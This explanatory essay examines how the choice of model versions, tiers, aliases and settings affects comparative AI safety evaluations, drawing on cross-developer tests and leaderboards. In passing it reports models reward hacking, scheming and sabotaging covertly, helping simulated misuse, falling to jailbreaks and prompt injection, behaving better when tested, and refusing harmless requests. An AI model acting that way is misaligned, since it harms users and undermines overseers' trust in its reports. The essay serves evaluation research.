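# Choosing Model Versions in Comparative AI Safety Evaluations

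## What a model version is and what a safety comparison claims about it

A comparative safety evaluation runs the same tests on language models from several developers and compares the results. Academics, government institutes, non-profits and sometimes the developers themselves run these evaluations. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models. Readers often treat the results as findings about the companies, but the tests cover particular models, often only one or two of the many each company offers. Choosing different models can widen, close or reverse the gap between two companies' results.

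### How a developer comes to have many models

AI developers release a succession of models. Each release is a *version*, with its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds) and its own behaviour. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are different versions. New versions can follow quickly. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed the dates in the company's model names as 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, 13 November for GPT-5.1 and 11 December for GPT-5.2.

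A *model family* is the series of versions that a developer releases under one product name. The recent members of the Claude Opus family, for example, are Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Anthropic's programming interface (API) reports the family name in a field called "line", which is "opus" for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Usage is loose, though, and the same document also calls all of Claude a family.

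A developer also sells models of different sizes and prices at the same time. A model's place in that range is its *tier*. In November 2026 Anthropic's range ran from Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), through Opus 5.5 at $4 and Sonnet 5.5 at $2, to Haiku 5.5, with prices starting at $0.10. OpenAI has put several tiers under one version number. Its catalogue, *Models*, lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the flagship, GPT-5.6 Terra as the compromise between intelligence and cost, and GPT-5.6 Luna for cheap bulk work. The name "GPT-5.6" alone therefore doesn't identify which model a study tested.

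Settings multiply the choices further. Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and the customer decides how much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for that version, from low to max. According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in Astra. Google also releases some models as previews, which it may withdraw at two weeks' notice. For part of 2026, it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a preview, next to a stable Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an evaluator who accepted only stable releases from the Gemini 3 series would have had to leave out the Pro model.

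The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had released in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the previous six weeks. Older versions stay on sale beside the new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed sixteen Claude models as active in early December 2026, some of them open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic had retired others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies when it does so.

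### Snapshots, aliases and served systems

An evaluator usually tests a model by sending requests to the developer's API under a model name. Some names always refer to the same release. A *snapshot* is a version fixed under a dated or numbered identifier, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. OpenAI offers snapshots so that customers can "lock in a specific version of the model".

Other names, called *aliases*, point to whichever version the provider currently assigns to them. On 19 May 2026 Google put its new Gemini 3.5 Flash behind the alias gemini-flash-latest, according to the copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026). An evaluator who used that alias for a test from 12 to 26 May would have tested two models under one name. Google does promise an email two weeks before such a switch. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Chat Latest* says only that the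 alias is updated regularly. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called a predecessor of that alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for a dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same undated form, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes this confusion as common. Product names in consumer apps identify a model even less precisely. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without changing its name.

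A snapshot is only one part of the *served system*, which is everything that produces the answer a user receives: the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), the filters, the settings, and any routing that sends some requests elsewhere. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an example. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. In Fable 5, separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send the requests they flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lifts some of these safeguards for a small group of approved users.

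Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions in ordinary use involved any such hand-over. But a misuse test consists largely of requests the classifiers are meant to catch, so an evaluator who sends Fable 5 many hacking requests may be scoring Opus 4.8 for much of the test. Anthropic says it informs users of each hand-over, so a careful evaluator can count them. The systems around a model can also change while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that updates to its routing, safety classifiers and sampling occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier. *Version Drift*, an essay on the shelf life of evaluations, concludes that evaluators test a configuration, which includes the model, interface, instructions, tools, filters and date.

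### What the tests measure and how to read a rate

Most safety tests of this kind measure one of three behaviours. Refusal tests send a model harmful requests, often disguised, and measure the share that draw a harmful answer, called the attack success rate. One of Anthropic's outside partners ran such a test on Fable 5 with requests for help in planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, and reported that the model complied with none of them, with or without 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. Tests of agents give a model a task, some tools and a rule, and the misalignment rate is the share of runs in which it knowingly breaks the rule. Deception tests check whether a model misleads the person it works for, for instance about what it has done.

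All three usually end in a rate: so many bad outcomes in so many runs. The rate is an estimate, because language models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next and because the prompts are a sample of those the evaluator could have written. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone may have moved the figure. For a rate p from n independent runs, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

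p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its violation rate is about 12% to 28%. If the evaluators repeated the 100 runs many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the rate the model would show over endless runs. With 200 violations in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%.

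Comparing two models' rates takes more data than estimating one, because both rates have sampling error. If one model breaks a rule in 20 of 100 runs and another in 30 of 100, the gap is 10 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the data are compatible with no difference. With 1,000 runs per model, the interval for the same gap is roughly 6 to 14 points.

When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives an interval of zero width, so this case needs a separate calculation. A model with a true violation rate of 3% would still have no violations in 100 runs about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05). Zero violations in 100 runs is therefore consistent with true rates up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with rates up to about 0.3%. These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Running twenty scenarios fifty times each gives less information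 than running a thousand different scenarios once each.

These intervals describe uncertainty about the model that the evaluators tested, not uncertainty from the choice of version. Ten thousand more runs would only narrow the interval around that model's rate, which does not help if that version was the wrong one for the question.

### From a score to a claim about a developer

A single score can end up supporting three claims of very different reach:

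- This version did X on this date.
- This developer's current models do X.
- This developer is better at alignment than that one.

A result from September 2026 shows how much these claims differ. OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to act on. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. These figures support a claim about what the two versions did on this one test, provided the 0% comes from enough runs.

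The claim that "OpenAI's models now stay within their authorised scope" is much broader than the two figures support. They don't cover GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI also released that month. By 17 November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra as well (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

The widest claim compares a model with the rest of the industry's models. OpenAI came close to making it when it introduced Astra as the best-aligned model in the world, but a comparison of two OpenAI models cannot support that. The claim also gives a cause for the difference in safety. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights but would score differently on a test of hacking requests, so a low attack success rate may reflect good filters around a model rather than its training. *Version Drift* recommends that outside evaluators report the change or difference they observed and withhold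 explanations they cannot check, which seems right here too.

The step from scores to developers can be set out as an argument:

1. The score measures the behaviour of the tested version.
2. That version represents its developer for the period the claim is about.
3. The evaluators chose the versions of all the developers in comparable ways.

Therefore the difference in scores reflects a difference between the developers.

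Premise 1 fails when something other than the named version produced the score. An alias may have switched to a different model partway through the evaluation, or a router may have passed the hard requests to an older model. The premise also fails if the grader misjudges answers, or if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would (evaluation awareness).

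Premise 2 fails when the developer has released newer models that behave differently, which a model's age alone does not show. GPT-5.6 Sol was about two months old when Astra appeared, and on OpenAI's scope test a result for Sol would have badly misdescribed the new flagship. Yet Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was low and similar to that in Opus 4.8, so on that assessment a study of the older model would still have described the newer one fairly well. Both findings come from the developers' own tests, but they suggest that applying an old result to a successor requires some evidence that the two models behave similarly, and that such evidence sometimes exists. The period the claim covers also matters, since a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains sound evidence about what Anthropic offered in late 2025. Even a new version can represent its developer poorly if the claim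 is about the most capable systems and the evaluators tested a small, cheap one.

Premise 3 fails when evaluators compare one developer's flagship with another's budget model, or one company's latest release with another's from the year before. Comparable versions can be hard to choose even when the same rule applies to every model. Requiring reasoning to be switched off excludes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which don't allow it, and leaves only lower tiers or older versions from those two companies. Matching by price can produce different pairings from one month to the next. According to TecAdmin, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 per million input tokens until 30 November 2026 and $4 afterwards, so price matching would pair it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November and Claude Opus 5.5 in December.

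Using outdated versions and choosing versions unevenly across developers distort a comparison in different ways, and a study can have either problem without the other. In an invented example, developer A's misalignment rate, the share of runs in which its model breaks the rules, is 40% for the old version and 10% for the new one. Developer B's rate is 30% for the old version and 12% for the new one.

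| Versions tested | A | B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 40% | 30% | +10 points |
| Both new | 10% | 12% | −2 points |
| A old, B new | 40% | 12% | +28 points |
| A new, B old | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

The study that tests both old versions chooses evenly, and it is right about the past: A did have the worse model. It misleads only a reader who takes it as a description of the present. The two mixed studies are wrong about both periods, since A was never 28 points worse than B at any one time, nor 20 points better. The general relation is simple:

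measured gap = current gap + (A's tested rate − A's current rate) − (B's tested rate − B's current rate).

If both developers' rates have changed by the same amount since the tested versions came out, the two brackets cancel, and a study of those outdated versions still gets the current gap right, though it gets both rates wrong. In the example they do not cancel, because A improved by 30 points and B by 18. If a developer's newer version behaves worse than its old one, the bracket changes sign and the outdated test makes that developer look better than it currently is. Comparing A's newest flagship with B's newest small model raises a separate problem, because the gap may come from the difference in tier even if every score is current.

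## How evaluators choose versions when they compare developers

Most evaluators cannot test every model that every developer sells, so they need a *selection rule* for deciding which versions to test. Some published comparisons describe their choice only with a word such as "latest". The project page of *A Safety Report*, a comparison by researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions, describes its subjects as the latest foundation models released in 2026 and lists GPT-5.2 first. But OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by November 2026 it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

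### Selection rules and the questions they suit

Evaluators who want to know how safe companies' best current products are can test each developer's newest flagship. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, did roughly this in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports on "four leading models", which FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), identifies as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI found none on the other two models, so the cost there is above $14,200.

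The rule is harder to apply to Google than to the others. Google had released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Flash is its cheaper tier. Google's newest model was therefore not its flagship, and FAR.AI's figure of $278 applies to only one of the two. If newer models tend to be safer, the rule also favours whichever company released a model just before the test.

Comparing only flagship models may make every company look safer against misuse than it is. FAR.AI warns that an attacker whom one model refuses can simply try another company's. The attacker can also try an older or cheaper model from the same company. A comparison of how much companies' products help attackers would therefore have to include the model with the weakest safeguards that each company still sells.

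Choosing the most widely used versions works well for studying what people encounter, but outsiders usually can't see usage figures for individual versions, so they have to guess or ask the developer. This approach favors companies that move users quickly to new models over those whose customers stay on old ones. That is fair when measuring users' exposure, but less fair when judging the quality of a company's current safety work.

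Comparing models from a common release window suits the historical question of which developer was ahead at a given time. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, a public dashboard, compares models without one. Every week it runs 500 prompts, 400 of them attacks, on each of six models. The two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, date from early 2026. The other four, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are all about a year older or more. Rerunning the prompts each week does not remove this age gap, so any general progress in safety between 2024 and 2026 counts in Anthropic's favour. A narrow release window may contain no flagship from some developers, but widening it favours those who released near its end.

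Matching models by tier or price suits a buyer who wants to know which company offers the safest model for the money. It favours companies that also put their best safety work into their cheap models. Company-level comparisons don't always match tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists one model per company, with scores from a Stanford benchmark where 1 is the best possible score. OpenAI's entry is GPT-5, then its flagship, at 0.93. Anthropic's is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the middle of its range, at 0.90. Z.ai's is GLM-4.5-Air, the smaller of two GLM-4.5 models, at 0.55, and the table has no score for the larger one. DeepSeek's entry, R1, belongs to a model line that first appeared in January 2025, eight months before Sonnet 4.5.

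Settings can matter as much as tier. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which covers 15 models, reports that turning on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate by 44.83 percentage points. Two evaluators could therefore choose the same xAI version, tier and price but report very different results if only one turned reasoning on.

The most capable model is the natural choice for questions about catastrophic harm, because a weaker model may be harmless only because it is incompetent. A company's most capable model isn't always its flagship on general sale. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, is restricted. Evaluators without access to such a model have to test a different one, which can favour companies that restrict their strongest systems. On capability tests, comparing each company's most capable model works against the company with the better model, since skill at sabotage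 comes partly from general skill.

Sometimes evaluators run whichever versions their test software supports. This saves time and reduces the risk of errors in new code, but it isn't a suitable way to answer any question about developers. It also tends to favour the company whose models the software was built for.

Evaluators who test several models per developer don't have to pick one. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and varied sharply with how the models were trained after their initial training. R1-Zero was an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Thaman also tested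 its sibling, DeepSeek-V3, to examine the effect of that training. A reader who treated R1-Zero's score as DeepSeek's would be judging the company by a model that few people used.

### Reasons to test older versions

An older version is sometimes the right one to test. Companies build software on a fixed snapshot and may keep it for as long as the provider offers it, because changing models means retesting the software. A study of what those companies' customers experience should test that snapshot.

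Older versions also help evaluators interpret results for new ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes relative capability assessments, in which developers compare a new model with previously evaluated ones to infer its relative risk. If the new model is no better at planning a biological attack than a predecessor that experts have examined at length, the developer has some reason to apply the earlier verdict to it. This works only if the developer gives both models the same test. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a platform that Concordia AI built to follow models from 15 developers, and criticises one-off outside evaluations because they don't track changes over time. An evaluator who replaces every model at each round has the same problem.

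Access can be steadier too. Anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can run the same version years later, while a new closed model may be available only as a preview or to selected customers. A careful study also takes months, and evaluators can't restart it whenever a company releases a new model.

These are good reasons to include an older version and to say that it is old, but not to present its score as the developer's current one.

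### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both companies published their results on 27 August. Their reports identify the models tested, so readers can see how much the conclusions depended on that choice.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic understood these four to be a representative sample of the most widely used OpenAI models on the API. OpenAI (2025) describes them as the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison.

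Besides usage, Anthropic considered compatibility with its tools. It left out o3-pro, which it called OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with the API those tools supported best. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. The sample reflected what people were using in June 2025 but did not include the top of OpenAI's range.

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 prompts, the auditor played users and set up situations in which a model might misbehave. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Both companies had relaxed some of the filters around their models, so the results describe the models more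 than the products people used.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear materials, make drugs or bombs, or plan terrorist attacks, and a direct request was often enough. Claude Opus 4 helped with many of the same things but resisted more and usually needed a more elaborate pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

Different selection rules would have put different models forward as OpenAI's representative in this comparison:

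| If the rule had been | OpenAI's model would have been | Anthropic's finding on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Most widely used | Probably GPT-4o | More permissive than either Claude model |
| Small reasoning model | o4-mini | Worse than Anthropic's best models |
| Strongest reasoning model the tools supported | o3 | About as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Flagship reasoning model | o3-pro | Not tested |
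| Newest at publication | GPT-5 | Not tested |

Using the same tests in the same month, an evaluator including only one OpenAI model could thus have reported that OpenAI was behind Anthropic on misuse or level with it, depending on which one they chose.

The verdict on a given model could also differ between parts of the same report. In its summary, Anthropic says that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models overall. Yet its detailed findings group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's finding that these three models often looked "somewhat more concerning than either Claude model". The favourable verdict is therefore much better supported for o3 than for o4-mini. But when Anthropic used a different auditor, which devised its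 own lines of attack in 50 sessions per model, o3 showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic ran its auditor on Claude with extended reasoning switched off, while OpenAI switched it on for Claude in most of its tests. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it on OpenAI's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims or deceives its overseers. The Claude models also resisted jailbreaks better without reasoning in one of OpenAI's tests.

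OpenAI's results also differed between Anthropic's models. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates, while Opus 4 with reasoning did about as badly as o4-mini. A reader who judged Anthropic by Opus, the larger and more expensive model, would have thought worse of the company than one who judged it by Sonnet. Both Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following system instructions over conflicting user instructions, although OpenAI had found the prompts by attacking particular versions of its own models.

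Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in some tests. Its auditor handled tools through a text format Anthropic had designed for Claude, rather than through the dedicated function in OpenAI's API. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts, often by announcing an action and then not taking it. Anthropic thought this complicated its tests of deception and self-preservation but did not much affect the results on misuse or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). That seems reasonable, since a model can give bomb-making advice without using a tool.

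In a test of covert sabotage, by contrast, the handicap probably made OpenAI's models look safer. Claude models carried out hidden harmful tasks without detection far more often than OpenAI's did, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to how well the models could work with its software, which discarded the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini between turns.

OpenAI replied to the findings by pointing to GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, after the tests and before publication. It said the model showed substantial improvements in sycophancy, hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and resistance to misuse, and cited its own evaluations and a new training method, safe completions. Those evaluations may well have been sound, but the joint exercise did not check them independently, because Anthropic had not run its auditor on GPT-5. The direct way to support OpenAI's reply would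 have been to run the auditor on GPT-5 with the same prompts and compare the result with GPT-4o's.

Some outside evidence existed by November. GPT-5 had the highest average of the eight models in the Stanford scores that the Future of Life Institute collected, so it probably refused harmful requests well by the standards of the time. The scores don't establish that it improved on earlier OpenAI models, since they include none, and they don't cover sycophancy or hallucination.

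Anthropic also had a newer version, Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise. Bowman and colleagues reported that it showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy compared with Opus 4, but this claim too rested on the developer's own tests. So when the reports came out, about seven weeks after testing ended, both companies told readers that the results no longer described their best models. The versions they tested were reasonable choices for early summer, but readers in late August needed to know that the choices dated from then.

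Anthropic said it looked for broad impressions of behaviour instead of precise differences because it had more access to and experience with its own models. OpenAI likewise said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons" and warned against sweeping claims. The exercise supports the finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse in the settings tested, but it doesn't support a ranking of the two companies.

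### Rival versions in developers' own comparisons

Developers have continued to test rivals' models without a joint exercise. Anthropic (2026) ran agent simulations in which models might act against the interests of the people they worked for. It tested 14 models in the summer of 2026, including six of its own: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6. The other eight were GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash; Grok 4.3; DeepSeek V4; and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

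Newer models from three of these companies were on the market by 29 July, when FAR.AI published its results for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. Anthropic's list omits its own Fable 5 as well as its rivals' newer models, so nothing here suggests that it compared its latest model with outdated competitors. The models it compared seem to date from roughly the same period, though they were no longer the newest by the end of the summer.

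The companies' shares of the list were much less even, which matters because Anthropic was searching for failures. Suppose every version, whoever made it, has a 20% chance of showing a serious failure in the simulations. A company with one version on the list has a 20% chance of appearing among the failures. If the chances are independent, a company with six versions has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Successive models from one company are not fully independent, so the true difference would be smaller, but Anthropic still gave itself more chances to show a failure than it gave xAI. If companies were ranked by their best result, the extra versions would help Anthropic instead.

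Evaluators who copy scores from rivals' system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests, may also mix results from different versions of a test. OpenAI (2026) revised its card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 September, adding an appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had updated some of its alignment evaluations by then, and the appendix gives Astra's results on the new versions. A rival who compared Sol's score in the appendix with Astra's in the original card might not be comparing results on the same test.

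### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker. It compares models on 17 benchmarks, including tests for reward hacking and prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. Three press accounts report some of the results: iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and a report by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. A dash in the table means that none of them gives the figure.

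| Model | Reward hacking | Successful prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% |

In these accounts, Google has one of the worst results for reward hacking and the two best for prompt injection, but the results come from different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from a cheaper tier and an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new flagship. Comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra combines the difference between companies with a difference in tier and an older Google generation.

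Gray Swan may have run Argon and Carbon on the reward-hacking test without the press mentioning their scores. If so, neither Google model can have scored better than 4.1%, because OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, including the two Claude models at 4.1%. Their results could still have been respectable or terrible. Gray Swan may instead have tested only Flash for reward hacking, perhaps because of cost or access. The press accounts don't show which happened, and they give no selection rule. The 62.8% score therefore supports a conclusion only about Gemini 3.8 Flash, not about Google's models in general.

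Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Flash and Astra. The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios. Even if it gave no more information than 25 independent runs, the 95% interval around Flash's rate would be about 44% to 82%, far above Astra's 0.8%. With 25 independent runs, however, sampling error could easily produce the 3.3-point difference between Astra and the two Claude models. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once or given partial scores, because a single failure in 25 runs would give a rate of 4%, higher than Astra's 0.8%.

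How many of the seven top places a company held depends partly on how many of its models were tested. According to UA.News, three more OpenAI models ranked behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI held at least four of the seven. A company with one model in the test could take only one place, however good that model was. OpenAI's count suggests that low rates were common across its tested models, which is more informative than one good score, but the count is an imperfect measure of the gap between companies.

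The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. No model in Thaman's benchmark, Google's included, exceeded 13.9%, while Flash reached 62.8% in Gray Swan's test, though both the models and the tasks differed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces results in which even the wording of the prompt changed the rate, from 80% with the original prompt to 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. A rate of 0.8% is a good result on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, but the same model could cheat much more on other tasks.

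Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also works for several of the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among its clients, and reports that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI foundation. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model then had the worst reported result for prompt injection, so the connection did not obviously get Nvidia a good score. Still, an evaluator that ranks its own clients has more reason than most to publish which versions it ran on each test and why, because testing one company's cheap model against another's flagship can change the ranking even if no one alters a score.

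## Studies that follow a model family over several versions

An evaluator who has only an old version's score might try to correct it for age. If violation rates fell by ten percentage points a year, a rate of 40% for a year-old version would suggest about 30% for the developer's current one. This correction works only if developers improve at a similar and steady rate. Several research groups have each run one test on successive versions of the same model families, and their results can be used to check this assumption.

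### Separating the developer from the release date

A simple model shows what the correction has to get right:

score = developer effect + (developer's trend × release date) + error.

Here the score is a violation rate, so lower is better, and the release date is measured in years from a fixed day. The developer effect is the expected rate for a version the developer released on that day. The trend is the yearly change in the rate, in percentage points, so it is negative for a developer whose models improve. The error covers sampling error and anything specific to one version, such as a mistake in its training.

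Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B each released a model with a violation rate of 60% in January 2025 and another with a rate of 40% in January 2026. Evaluators then test A's older model and B's newer one, with 1,000 runs per model. They measure a gap of 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 24 points. The gap is statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the 12 months between the two releases, because A and B had the same rate on each date.

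Evaluators who knew that both trends were −20 could remove the gap by subtracting 20 points from A's score. But they can't work out the trends from the two scores alone. If neither developer ever improved and A was always 20 points worse, they would measure the same 60% and 40%. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need to test at least two versions from each developer. A line can be drawn through any two points, so they need a third version to check whether the rate follows a line.

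The versions also need to come from overlapping periods. If all of A's date from 2024 and all of B's from 2026, any comparison of their trends requires extrapolating one of them into years without data.

### A downward trend across 72 models

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of general improvement. Nakao and Takemoto used 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, to plan the actions of a simulated robot in a hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. GPT-5.4 judged the responses against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses in which it found at least one breach.

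Violation rates ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%, with a mean of 54.4%, and newer models tended to have lower rates. The Spearman correlation, which compares the models' order by release date with their order by violation rate, was −0.612. A value of −1 would mean that each model had a lower rate than all the older ones, and 0 would mean no consistent relation. Squaring −0.612 gives 0.37, so release order accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the safety ranking. Among the 26 proprietary models the correlation was −0.403, so release order accounts for about a sixth of the variation.

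A correlation like this can appear even if no developer improves, as long as the safer developers contribute the newer models. The Llama models in the sample belong to the 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, all from 2024, and averaged 80.7%. The Claude models start with Claude 4, from 2025, and averaged 13.5%. These two groups alone would produce a downward slope. But Nakao and Takemoto also looked within families and found that the rates of Claude and GPT models fell consistently with release date. The trend was weaker or changed direction for Gemini and Qwen.

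The same problem affects the family averages. The GPT group goes back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a rate of 93.3%, while the Gemini group begins with Gemini 2.5. The averages, 36.9% for GPT models and 28.0% for Gemini models, seem to put OpenAI behind Google, but leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo alone would lower the average of the dozen or so GPT models to about 32%.

Nakao and Takemoto also fitted a variant of the equation above to 45 open-weight models from four families, adding model size as a factor. After accounting for size and release date, they found almost no difference between the families. Much of the apparent difference between developers may therefore have come from the age and size of their models. They call this suggestive, since four families are very few for such an estimate.

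That result has two weaknesses as a correction for evaluators to use. The equation gave every family the same trend, so it could not show whether one was improving faster than another. Individual models were also far from the fitted line, with a residual variance of 0.022, so a typical model's rate differed from its predicted rate by about 15 percentage points. A prediction for one new model would need a margin of roughly 29 points either way, which is wider than many of the gaps reported in comparative evaluations.

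A violation rate can also fall because models become more cautious overall. When the researchers rewrote the 270 instructions as harmless requests, Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them. Within both the Claude and Gemini families, versions with lower violation rates tended to refuse more harmless requests, though each family had only seven models. Such refusals can also be unsafe, for example when a robot won't fetch a patient's water. The judging has limits too, since GPT models wrote almost all the instructions and judged all the responses, and the researchers checked only 45 of the judgements by hand.

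### Families that get worse before they get better

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated search for successful attacks on four Gemma generations, using three random seeds for each. The average attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

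An evaluator who drew a line through the first two generations would have predicted about 17% for Gemma 3, half the rate Mitra measured. A line through Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 would have predicted 48% for Gemma 4, about four times the measured rate. The overall rates also combine categories that moved in opposite directions. Between Gemma 1 and Gemma 4, the success rate for cybercrime fell from 70.4% to 1.9%, while the rate for misinformation rose from 7.4% to 52.8%, though this last figure varied widely between runs.

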